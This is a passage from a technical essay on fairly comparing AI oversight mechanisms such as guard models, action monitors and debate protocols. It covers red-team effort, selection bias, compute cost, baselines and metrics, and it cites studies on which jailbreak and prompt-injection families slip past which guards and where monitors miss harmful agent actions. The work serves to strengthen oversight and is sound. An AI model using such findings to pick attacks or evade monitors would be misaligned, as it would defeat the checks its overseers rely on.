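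Publishing miss rates for several levels of effort is better than publishing a miss rate for only one. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose measuring effort as time. Each red team member produces a curve relating hours spent to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. If the system would have banned an account, the attacker keeps it, but the testers add the estimated time needed to get a new one. This lets testers measure the value of bans without interrupting the attack.

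Clymer and colleagues also explain how time affects risk. Suppose a malicious user needs answers to 100 requests and could use five a day, so the project would take 20 days without safeguards. If getting past Mechanism A takes ten days and getting past B takes 40, the project takes 30 days with A and 60 with B. B's advantage over A depends on how many malicious users would give up between day 30 and day 60, which experts have to estimate. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but hours of effort are easier to connect to an attacker's decisions than a miss rate is.

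The attackers must also want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for defeating the safeguards, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer, since they may want the product to pass. For a head-to-head comparison, the same people should attack both mechanisms. Half should start with A and half with B, because they will get better with practice. If the attackers are AI agents, hours are a poor measure of effort, so testers should match the number of queries and the computing cost instead.

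Carlini and colleagues describe two useful checks. The first is to double the effort put into the attacks and see whether they succeed more often. If A's miss rate is still rising when the testing stops but B's has levelled off, the test understates A's weakness. The second is to run the attacks on a system with no defence, or with one known to be weak. If an attack fails even there, its failure against A is no evidence that A works.

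Testers should also allow the same number of attempts and run them all, because estimating the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one can give the wrong answer. CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. The average reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder than others.

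When a team can't adapt its attacks to one of the mechanisms within the budget, it is better to record "not adapted" for that mechanism than a low miss rate from a weaker test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which tests combinations of defences against attackers who know which defences they face, identifies the one defence for which the attacks couldn't be adapted within the budget.

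### Average and worst case

Summarizing results across several attack families requires another choice. The table shows miss rates for two hypothetical mechanisms at the same false-positive rate.

| Attack family | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 20% |
| Second | 10% | 20% |
| Third | 40% | 25% |
| Plain average | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| Worst case | 40% | 25% |

A wins on the average and B on the worst case. The plain average assumes that each family accounts for a third of attacks. If the third family has a share w and the other two are equally common, the overall miss rates are

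A: 7.5(1 − w) + 40w = 7.5 + 32.5w

B: 20(1 − w) + 25w = 20 + 5w.

These are equal when w = 12.5/27.5, or about 45%. B is better if the third family makes up a larger share of the attacks.

The way testers divide attacks into families can have the same effect. If they split the third family into two near-identical halves and count each as a family, its share rises to half. A's average becomes 23.75% and B's 22.5%, although nobody has added a new kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against applying many nearly identical attacks, which is one reason to group attacks before averaging.

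The average is the better guide if the mix of attacks will stay roughly the same after the operator installs the mechanism. This is plausible for accidents and for users who copy attacks they find online. Determined attackers will look for the weakest point, so if the operator installs A, the third family's share will probably grow beyond 45%, which makes the worst case more relevant. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks image classifiers separately by average and worst-case performance, so readers can choose which to use.

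The ranking of real guard models also depends on the attack family. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on running such models on encrypted text, compares three of them on six families of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content. Llama Guard let through 3% of the attacks in the GCG family, while GradSafe let through 77%. In the AutoDAN family, Llama Guard let through 21% and GradSafe only 4%. Llama Guard let through fewer attacks on average, 38.7% compared with 62.3%. Their worst cases are nearly equal, since both let through at least 98.5% of the attacks in a third family, ActorAttack.

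Chance also tends to inflate the worst-case miss rate, and the effect grows with the number of families tested. Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is 20% for every family and testers use 20 cases from each. The highest measured miss rate will average about 28% with three families and about 34% with ten. Testers should therefore use the same families and the same number of cases for every mechanism.

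Neither summary accounts for how harmful an attack is. The five tasks behind CAISI's 57% ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An operator may reasonably prefer a mechanism that misses more of the emails if it misses fewer of the thefts.

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting, for each case, whether any of the attacks succeeds. For an oversight mechanism, testers would try every family on the same set of harmful tasks and calculate

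per-task miss rate = tasks on which at least one attack gets past / all tasks.

They argue that this is more useful than reporting that one defence is better against one attack and the other against another. But the table above doesn't contain enough information to calculate the per-task miss rate. If the misses from different attack families overlap as much as possible, the rate is 40% for A and 25% for B. If they never fall on the same task, it is 55% for A and 65% for B. If they are independent, it is 48.7% for A and 52.0% for B, which puts A slightly ahead. Testers therefore have to publish the result for each task.

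The per-task rate suits a threat model in which attackers can try every family and a flagged attempt has no consequences. If the first flag ends the attack, attackers have to choose one family, and the highest rate for a single family is closer to what they can achieve.

### Attacks selected with a mechanism under test

Testers often try many candidate attacks and keep the successful ones to make the test difficult. If they select attacks using one of the mechanisms being compared, they bias the comparison against that mechanism. Suppose they write 1,000 attacks, of which 100 get past mechanism A, 200 get past mechanism B and 60 get past both. Of the full set, A catches 900 and B catches 800. But if the testers keep only the 100 attacks that get past A, A catches none of them and B catches 40.

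| Attacks kept | Number | A's miss rate | B's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Those that got past A | 100 | 100% | 60% |
| Those that got past B | 200 | 30% | 100% |
| Those that got past A or B | 240 | 42% | 83% |
| Those that A flagged | 900 | 0% | 16% |

If mechanism A misses half as many attacks as mechanism B, but the testers keep only the attacks that got past A, then A's miss rate is necessarily 100% and B looks much better. Keeping every attack that got past at least one mechanism is less harmful. This removes only the attacks that both caught, so A still misses half as many as B, but both miss rates are far too high.

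The last row shows the opposite error, which can happen when testers use a mechanism to confirm that their cases are harmful. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) warns that verifying samples with anti-malware products can add "a huge bias", especially if the same products then take the test. It recommends checking what a sample does. For AI transcripts, people or a separate program should check whether the harm occurred.

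Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of such selection on 18 language models. They took four sets of questions about language and common sense, used one model at a time to filter out the easy questions, and tested all 18 models on the rest. Almost every model fell in the ranking when it had served as the filter, and none rose. The filter and the tested model were separately trained versions of one base model, so the effect didn't require them to be identical. If testers use one monitor to select attacks, another monitor built on the same language model may therefore share its disadvantage.

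The rankings also changed with the choice of filter in other cases. On one set, most models answered 80% to 90% of the original questions correctly, but none got more than 45% right after the strongest model had filtered the questions. Guessing would have got about a third right. With the scores so close together, a few questions could change a model's rank.

Filtering also left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Filtering attacks could similarly leave a larger share of mislabeled ones. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 attacks in the example are actually harmless and A correctly lets all of them through. They make up 2% of the full set but 20% of the attacks that got past A. People should therefore check the labels of successful attacks especially carefully.

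Adapting attacks to a mechanism also involves selection, but testers can avoid the error by using A's responses to improve their attacks on one group of tasks, then running the final attack policy unchanged on new tasks. The result has to include the attempts that A catches. A's miss rate can then be anything from 0% to 100%.

Testers may also want to exclude attacks that wouldn't cause harm even without oversight. They can find these by running the attacks with no oversight mechanism, which doesn't favour any of the mechanisms being compared. Excluding them can change the results considerably. In *HE-Guardrail*, a guard model called JBShield stopped 23% of attacks on average, but attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time with or without it, so the ones it stopped would apparently have failed anyway.

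### Why the test attacks should stand for real harm

Even with equal effort and no selection error, people can disagree about what the miss rates mean, because the attacks were made for a test. A developer whose monitor does badly against strong attacks may object that no real attacker would try that hard, or that the transcripts look unnatural. Sometimes the objection is justified. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Such tests might also lead an operator to reject a monitor that would have caught nearly every real attack.

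Weak attacks can make an oversight mechanism look safer than it is. Carlini and colleagues use the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker won't choose inputs at random. A low miss rate on easy cases is therefore poor evidence of how well a mechanism will perform against an attacker who is looking for hard ones.

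Some results are informative despite this dispute. If a monitor misses many weak attacks, it will almost certainly miss many strong ones of the same kind. If it catches nearly all attacks from skilled people who had plenty of time and knew how it worked, that is good evidence that less capable attackers will fail too. Results are harder to interpret when a monitor misses few weak attacks but many strong ones, because the evaluator then has to argue which attacks represent the harm the operator expects.

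Real incidents would be the most direct evidence. AMTSO's ideal test samples are recent, varied and common in the real world, and testers collect them independently of the companies whose products they test. For AI agents, collections of real incidents are still small, like the 52 real actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode. They also leave out any incident that nobody noticed, which may be the kind monitors are worst at catching. Even so, evaluators should include the incidents they have and check whether the mechanisms rank in the same order on them as on the test attacks.

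For malicious users, Clymer and colleagues show what the rest of the argument could look like. Their example concerns novices who have less than $30,000 and work alone. The evaluator has to give evidence that:

- the test requests resemble what such people would ask for
- the red team is more skilled than they are, on average
- it has at least the same money, tools and information
- it has good reasons to try hard.

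If all of this is true, novices should generally need more time than the red team did. The argument wouldn't work for a well-funded criminal group, because its members might be more skilled than the red team.

The argument is harder to make when the threat is the AI system itself. Before deployment, nobody has examples of what a particular agent will do wrong in real use, and the evaluator can't easily show that a red team is at least as capable as the agent. Evidence from strong attacks is still useful, but the claim that they represent the worst the agent could do needs its own justification. Adapted attacks are a poor guide to an agent's honest mistakes, and past accidents are a better one, because an agent that deletes the wrong database by accident isn't trying to avoid detection.

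Comparing two mechanisms sometimes takes less argument about which attacks are realistic than estimating absolute risk does. If mechanism A misses fewer cases than mechanism B in every attack family and at every level of effort, A is the better choice whichever of those attacks turn out to be realistic. If the ranking changes between attack families or levels of effort, the evaluator has to decide which results matter most for the stated threat. The reasons for that decision are best written down before the test, because afterwards each developer will be tempted to call the attacks that beat its own mechanism unrealistic.

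## Giving every mechanism the same conditions

A comparison can be unfair even when both mechanisms are tested against the same attacks. One may run on a newer language model, read more of the transcript or cost ten times as much to run. Its developer may have spent months tuning it, while the testers left the other on its default settings. Any of these differences can change a miss rate by more than the difference the testers are trying to measure.

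### Six conditions to equalise or report

| Condition | How it can distort a comparison | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | One mechanism runs on a much stronger model. | Run every mechanism on the same models, and on more than one. |
| What the mechanism may read | One reads the agent's reasoning, the other only its commands. | Offer every mechanism the same records, and report what each one reads. |
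| Computing cost | One calls a model ten times per case, the other once. | Set a shared limit, or report cost and delay beside the error rates. |
| Tuning effort | One team tries 50 sets of instructions, the other tries one. | Allow the same number of versions or hours of work. |
| Labelled examples | One developer has thousands, the other has none. | Give every developer the same labelled cases. |
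| Who runs the test | A developer configures its own product well and a competitor's badly. | Have an independent team run everything, after each developer has checked its own settings on practice cases. |

The underlying model can matter as much as the mechanism. Pramod and colleagues ran their action monitor with the same instructions on several sizes of Qwen3.5. On prompt injections, the monitor's first flag fell in the harm window for 26% of harmful transcripts with the smallest version and 94% with the largest. If two developers had each published one of these results, using slightly different instructions, readers might well have attributed the gap to the instructions.

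It also matters which model wrote the test cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that screen prompts and answers for harm. In the first run, a small model made by Mistral detected about 97% of harmful cases and won by a wide margin. This looked suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic cases. After the researchers had another model paraphrase those cases, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

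Every mechanism can be offered the same records without being made to read them all. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that current monitors often perform better with less information, so a monitor may do better if it reads only some of the records.

Who runs the test can also affect the result. Waibl and colleagues point to an index of such systems from the company Guardrails AI, whose own products lead most of the categories. This doesn't prove bias, since the company may simply make good products, but a buyer can't tell whether they lead because they are better or because of how the company ran the test.

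### Fixed resources or a shared budget

Testers can make conditions equal in two ways. They can hold resources fixed, so that every mechanism uses the same model, reads the same text and writes the same amount. Or they can set a budget, such as one cent per session, and let each developer spend it however works best.

Fixed resources are better for finding out why one mechanism outperforms another. If two monitors differ only in their instructions, any real difference in their results comes from the instructions. A shared budget is better for choosing what to install, because an operator pays for the whole mechanism and has no reason to make a cheap classifier and an expensive monitor use the same model.

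Holding a setting fixed can also accidentally stop a mechanism from working. Pramod and colleagues limited how much text a monitor could write before giving its score. In its default mode, the model Qwen3.6 27B used the entire allowance on reasoning and never reached the score. One monitor that used this model had an AUC of 0.500 in the default mode, no better than guessing, and 0.967 with the mode switched off. The researchers suggest checking for this problem by counting how many different scores a monitor gives. The faulty monitor gave 10, while the working one gave 303.

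A shared prompt can have a milder version of this effect. Waibl and colleagues gave all the general-purpose models the same instructions, which asked about harm. None of them caught more than 69.2% of prompt injections, while PIGuard, a detector designed for this task, caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The shared instructions put the models on equal terms with each other but not with PIGuard, and the researchers acknowledge that instructions written for injections might have narrowed the gap.

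A mechanism's performance also depends on how the developer spends the budget. According to *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, combining three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as combining three copies of the same one. If testers require all three calls to go to the same monitor, they will underestimate what three calls can achieve.

### What a language-model monitor costs

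To set a budget in money, testers need to estimate what each mechanism costs. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their providers charge a separate price for each direction. Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of monitoring one transcript, which in simpler notation is

cost = a · Σ rₜ + b · k · Σ wₜ.

The sums run over the decision points t, when the monitor gives a score. At each one, it reads rₜ tokens at price a and writes wₜ tokens at price b. If it writes several answers and averages their scores, k is the number of answers.

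The cost depends heavily on how much the monitor reads each time. Suppose a transcript has N messages of L tokens each and the monitor gives a score after every message. If it reads only the latest message, it reads NL tokens in total. If it rereads the whole history, it reads L tokens the first time, 2L the second and so on, which adds up to

L(1 + 2 + … + N) = L · N(N + 1)/2.

For long transcripts, this is close to LN²/2, so it grows with the square of the length. The table gives the cost for messages of 200 tokens and scores of 100 written tokens, at invented prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

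| Transcript | Tokens read, latest message only | Tokens read, whole history | Cost, latest message only | Cost, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 messages | 14,400 | 525,600 | $0.05 | $0.56 |
| 144 messages | 28,800 | 2,088,000 | $0.10 | $2.16 |

Doubling the length of a transcript doubles the number of tokens processed by a monitor that reads only the latest message, but nearly quadruples the number for one that rereads everything each time. A benchmark with short transcripts therefore understates the cost of rereading the history in long sessions. A developer can limit this growth by scoring less often or by letting the monitor read only the last few messages. Many providers also charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which lowers the price of rereading but not the number of tokens.

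Written reasoning also uses many more tokens, and it doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues compared four sets of instructions with versions that asked the monitor to reason step by step first. On Qwen3.6, the reasoning multiplied the written tokens by 38 to 113 and lowered the AUC slightly every time. On Gemma 4, it raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. It also multiplied the written tokens by 49 to 80 in the three cases where the researchers recorded both counts.

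A mechanism's cost depends on how the operator runs the model as well as on how many tokens it uses. Waibl and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 prompts with the guard model Qwen3Guard costs $0.129 one at a time and $0.004 in batches. Testers should run every mechanism the same way, and in a way the operator could use in practice. For example, a monitor that has to approve each command before it runs may not be able to wait for a batch to fill.

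### A selective monitor and a full one

Operators often can't afford to run their best monitor on everything. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), AI developers tend to run cheaper monitors broadly and keep stronger ones for riskier activity. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measured what a similar arrangement saves and misses.

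The paper's mechanism has two stages. Fixed rules first pick out actions that might be risky, such as sending data out after opening a sensitive file. A language model then reads the task and the agent's recent activity, and rates the pending action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The mechanism flags the whole run after one malicious rating or three suspicious ones. It is a monitor because it judges an agent's actions, though the paper calls each check an audit.

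Zhang and colleagues compared this selective monitor with one that checks every action. Both used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and monitored the same 149 recorded runs of agents doing office work. The researchers also had a language model improve the selective monitor's rules and instructions over five rounds, using 80 labelled runs of other tasks.

| Monitor | Harmful runs detected | Benign runs flagged | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
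|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Selective, before tuning | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Selective, after tuning | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The full monitor detected more, while the tuned selective monitor raised half as many false alarms and used less than a third of the tokens. The two monitors therefore didn't spend the same budget. With the full monitor's budget, the selective monitor's developers could have checked more actions or gotten a second opinion on doubtful ones.

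Tuning its instructions nearly doubled the selective monitor's detection rate, so a comparison between a tuned mechanism and an untuned one may mostly measure the tuning. The paper describes tuned instructions only for the selective monitor, so that monitor's lower false-positive rate could come from better instructions rather than from checking fewer actions. Running the full monitor with the tuned instructions would separate the two effects.

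Ten harmful runs that only the full monitor detected give some evidence of how much the selection itself reduced detection. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action, such as a click that the record identified only by a number. In the other five, the selective monitor checked the relevant actions but rated them too mildly.

The shared flagging rule also favoured the full monitor. The full monitor made about eight checks per run, so it had many more chances to collect three suspicious ratings than a monitor that made two or three checks. When Zhang and colleagues counted only malicious ratings, the selective monitor detected 51 harmful runs and flagged 3 benign ones, and the full monitor detected 50 and flagged 5. The full monitor's lead in detection therefore depended on the shared rule.

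Two other results make the exact figures uncertain. Fourteen of the selective monitor's 59 detections happened only because the model's provider refused to process the transcript, which the researchers counted as a flag. An operator who runs a different model might not get those detections. On a separate set of 33 benign runs, tuning raised the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 24.2%, so the lower rate in the main test may not hold elsewhere.

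The savings also depend on how tokens are priced and on the mix of cases. Suppose previously processed text costs a tenth of the normal reading price and written text costs five times the normal reading price. The untuned selective monitor used 29% fewer tokens than the full one, but at these prices it would be only about 9% cheaper, because it read a smaller share of its text at the discount. The tuned version would still cost about a third as much as the full monitor. More than half of the test runs were harmful, but nearly all real sessions are benign, so an operator should estimate the cost from benign sessions.

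### The best strategy depends on the model

Using the same model for every mechanism removes one unfair advantage, but the resulting ranking may hold only for that model. *No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) compared five monitoring strategies on five models and two types of task. One of the strategies was debate, in which models argue about a case and a judge gives the verdict.

GPT-5 did well enough by just reading the agent's record and giving a score. The older GPT-4o gained 0.31 in AUC from "blind" debate, in which the judge reads only the debaters' arguments and not the record. Researchers who tested only GPT-4o would have recommended blind debate, while those who tested only GPT-5 would have found no need for it. Blind debate had the best average over all five models, but an operator who uses one model can do better by choosing the strategy that suits it. The best strategy also varied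 with the type of task.

Testers should therefore run every strategy on every model and publish all the results in a grid, with a column for each model. If money is short, testing two very different models is more informative than testing two similar ones. A developer who claims that a strategy is better in general needs to show that it outperforms the others on most of the models. An operator needs only the column for the model it plans to use.

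### A fair baseline for debate

Researchers also study debate as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two agents argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, a person or a model, decides which is right. Earlier experiments measured how often the judge was right and compared debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to both this measure and the use of consultancy as the baseline.

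To argue against judge accuracy as a measure, the researchers imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school maths problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be over 90% accurate and could beat any protocol with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight and the judge would still believe the agent if it began to lie.

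Consultancy is a weak baseline because experimenters usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so half the time the judge hears only a strong argument for the wrong answer. If debate beats consultancy under these conditions, we learn little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they often hear only the wrong one.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an agent does by telling the truth. They run the protocol twice for each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p₀ the probability that it gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

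log p₁ − log p₀.

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means the agent gains by being honest. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0, as it should be, because the agent gains nothing by being honest.

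In their experiment, the researchers used a version of the score that avoids infinite values. It equals 2(p₁ − p₀), so it ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with no argument | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over consultancy is at least 1.0, but its lead over a judge who hears no arguments is less than 0.2. Debate therefore looks either very valuable or slightly useful, depending on the baseline. Consultancy did so much worse than the judge alone that talking to the consultant seems to have misled the judge.

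The experiment was small. It used 100 school maths problems, one judge model (GPT-4o mini) and three models as agents, two of which also took part with a calculator. The agents argued for false answers because the researchers told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently. The scores are also averages, but the researchers note that a highly capable AI system might do serious damage with a single rare success.

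A more recent test is fairer to consultancy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used debate to produce reward labels, verdicts on whether an answer is correct, which developers could use to train a model. A proposer writes an answer and defends it. In the debate version, a critic then agrees or disagrees, and both make their case to a weaker judge. The consultancy version has no critic, and the consultant defends its own answer, so it is not forced to argue for something it thinks is false.

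The test used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge. The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 percentage points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the two pairs with no clear difference, judges checked the answer less often once they had a critic to rely on.

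Part of debate's lead over consultancy depended on the judge's instructions. For one pair, simpler instructions reduced the lead from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate did better only because it used more computing power. On programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap, so the critic seems to have contributed something that more one-sided argument could not. They call this check preliminary and did not run it on the logic puzzles. The judge did just as well when they removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening statement, so a mechanism that uses less computing power than full debate would probably win if every mechanism had the same amount.

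### Always include a plain baseline

McHugh criticised the DARPA trials for comparing research detectors with an untuned keyword counter. Developers of AI oversight mechanisms can avoid a similar mistake by including a general-purpose model with a one-sentence instruction in their comparisons. It takes minutes to set up and may be the strongest competitor.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, did this with BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O. They tested five specialised products that screen users' prompts and six general models that they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The prompts included harmful questions asked directly and similar ones disguised by jailbreaks. All six general models ranked above all five products. The table shows the best general model and three of the products.

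| System | Direct harmful prompts detected | Disguised harmful prompts detected | False-positive rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simply asked | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |

The paper's summary table seems to have its two detection headings swapped, judging by the paper's separate breakdown of direct prompts. LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no plainly worded harmful questions, which suggests that it had learned to recognise jailbreak phrasing rather than harmful content.

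The overall score calls for some caution. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers' blog post about the paper, half of the score comes from avoiding false positives and a quarter from each kind of detection. A program that flagged either nothing or everything would therefore score 0.5. The score also leaves out harmless questions in jailbreak wording, although the researchers report that some products flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe in that form.

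The conditions weren't equal either. NeMo ran on GPT-3.5, an older model than the general ones, so its lower score may be due more to the model than to the product. Running NeMo's instructions on GPT-4 would have tested this. The researchers also tested direct questions on some products designed only to detect jailbreaks or prompt injections, because a deployed filter would have to handle both. They accept that checking every prompt with a large general model adds cost and delay, but consider this worthwhile for critical uses.

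The result has changed since those tests in early 2025. In BELLS-O, the best specialised systems matched the best general models at recognising harmful prompts and answers, and specialised systems were typically about five times faster. General models did better on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard, a specialised system, detected 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in jailbreak wording. Specialised detectors did better on prompt injections, as described above.

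The plain baseline was useful in both studies. In the first, it beat products that companies were selling, and in the later one, it showed where specialised systems had caught up. Testers should run it once with the one-sentence instruction and once with the same labelled examples and tuning effort as the other mechanisms. If a new monitor beats only the untuned version, its advantage may come from the tuning, in which case an operator could get the same benefit by spending an afternoon improving the baseline's instructions.

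## Measuring safety against usefulness

Even when two mechanisms are tested under the same conditions, one often stops more harm while the other disrupts less ordinary work. To choose between them, an operator needs measures that remain meaningful in real use, where harmful tasks are far rarer than in a test set.

### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful tasks at a 1% false-positive rate flags 8 harmful tasks and about 1,000 benign ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

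The share of flags that are correct is the monitor's precision. If π is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate,

precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

People who judge an alarm by the detector's error rates and ignore the base rate π commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

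Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both at a false-positive rate of 0.1% also raises 100 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%, or one false alarm a day, for two-thirds of the alarms to be correct. The catch rate matters much less. At that lower false-positive rate, catching only 70% of intrusions would reduce the share of correct alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson also reviewed published results for real detectors, and several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this network.

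The same is true of the AI monitor. If it caught all 10 harmful tasks, its precision would rise only from 0.8% to 1.0%. It would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.008% for half its flags to be correct while still catching 8.

When the base rate of harmless tasks is high, a developer can also make a monitor look more effective than it is by reporting the share of passed tasks that are harmless. For this monitor that share is 99.998%, but 99.99% of all tasks were harmless to begin with.

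Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend that test data have a realistic mix of attacks and normal traffic. That is hardly practical when harm is this rare, because a test set with 100 harmful tasks would need about a million benign ones. Testers can instead measure the two error rates separately and calculate the precision for several plausible base rates. The monitor above has a precision of about 7% if 100 tasks a day are harmful, 0.8% if 10 are, and 0.08% if one is.

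### Where summary measures mislead

Developers often combine both kinds of error in one number. The table compares two invented monitors, each with only one threshold. Monitor A is the one above, and Monitor B catches 90% of harmful tasks at a 10% false-positive rate.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, half of cases harmful | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 99.0% | 90.0% |
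| F1, half of cases harmful | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| F1, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| g-mean² | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Harmful tasks caught at a 1% review budget | 80% | 9% |

B is slightly ahead on accuracy, F1 and AUC when half the cases are harmful, but far behind on the measures that reflect real use. The last row assumes that B's operator has staff to review only a tenth of its flags and chooses which ones at random.

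At the real base rate, a program that never flags anything would beat both monitors on accuracy. The formula for F1 shows a similar weakness:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Since FP grows with the number of benign cases, F1 depends on the test set's share of harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark for this reason.

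*ScopeJudge* (2026) tests monitors that check security-testing agents' commands before they run. It reports F1 but recommends two operating points instead of the setting with the highest F1. One keeps recall high at low cost, and the other raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply. The paper chooses these because a miss lets an unauthorised action go ahead, whereas a false positive only sends a legitimate one to a person, though too many false positives may lead to approval fatigue.

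Researchers at OpenAI needed a measure that doesn't depend on the mix. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, compared how easily a monitor can predict what different models are doing. Some models misbehave more often than others in the same test, so F1 could differ between them even if the monitor worked equally well on both. The researchers multiply the true-positive rate by the true-negative rate instead:

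g-mean² = (1 − m)(1 − f).

G-mean² is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, the share of harmful cases a monitor flags and the share of benign cases it lets through. Squaring the mean penalises failures more heavily. A monitor that flags everything has a g-mean² of 0, although its F1 would be 0.95 on a test set that is 90% harmful. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of harmful cases and 99% of benign cases has a g-mean² of 0.98 on any mix, while its F1 falls from 0.99 when half the cases are harmful to 0.02 when one in 10,000 is. Flagging half of all cases at random gives a g-mean² of 0.25.

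This makes g-mean² a good choice for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. It is a poor guide for an operator with few reviewers, because one percentage point of false positives counts about as much as one point of misses. B scores higher than A on g-mean², but on 100,000 tasks a day it catches one more harmful task and raises 9,000 more false alarms. Cutting A's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would eliminate 900 of its 1,000 daily false alarms but raise its g-mean² only from 0.792 to 0.799.

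The AUC has a different weakness because it counts performance at thresholds that no operator could use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. One predicted whether an agent was about to obey an injected instruction. Its AUC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen beforehand for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed.

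Part of the gap arises because the AUC ranked single attempts, while the 5% false-positive budget applied to whole cases. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a flag on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. If errors were independent, a 5% false-positive rate per attempt would become about 40% per case, so the threshold had to be much stricter than the AUC suggests. There were fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao had required in advance, so Gao treats the result as insufficiently supported.

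Pramod and colleagues' results show a similar gap, with the same unit of analysis throughout. On decomposition attacks, their content monitor had an AUC of 0.945 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.941 with the smallest Qwen3.5 model. At a 10% review budget, it caught 54.9% of attacks with Haiku and 88.3% with Qwen. Haiku ran on only a quarter of the cases, and its scores were whole numbers, which allow fewer thresholds than Qwen's averages of five ratings.

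### Setting a threshold for a review budget

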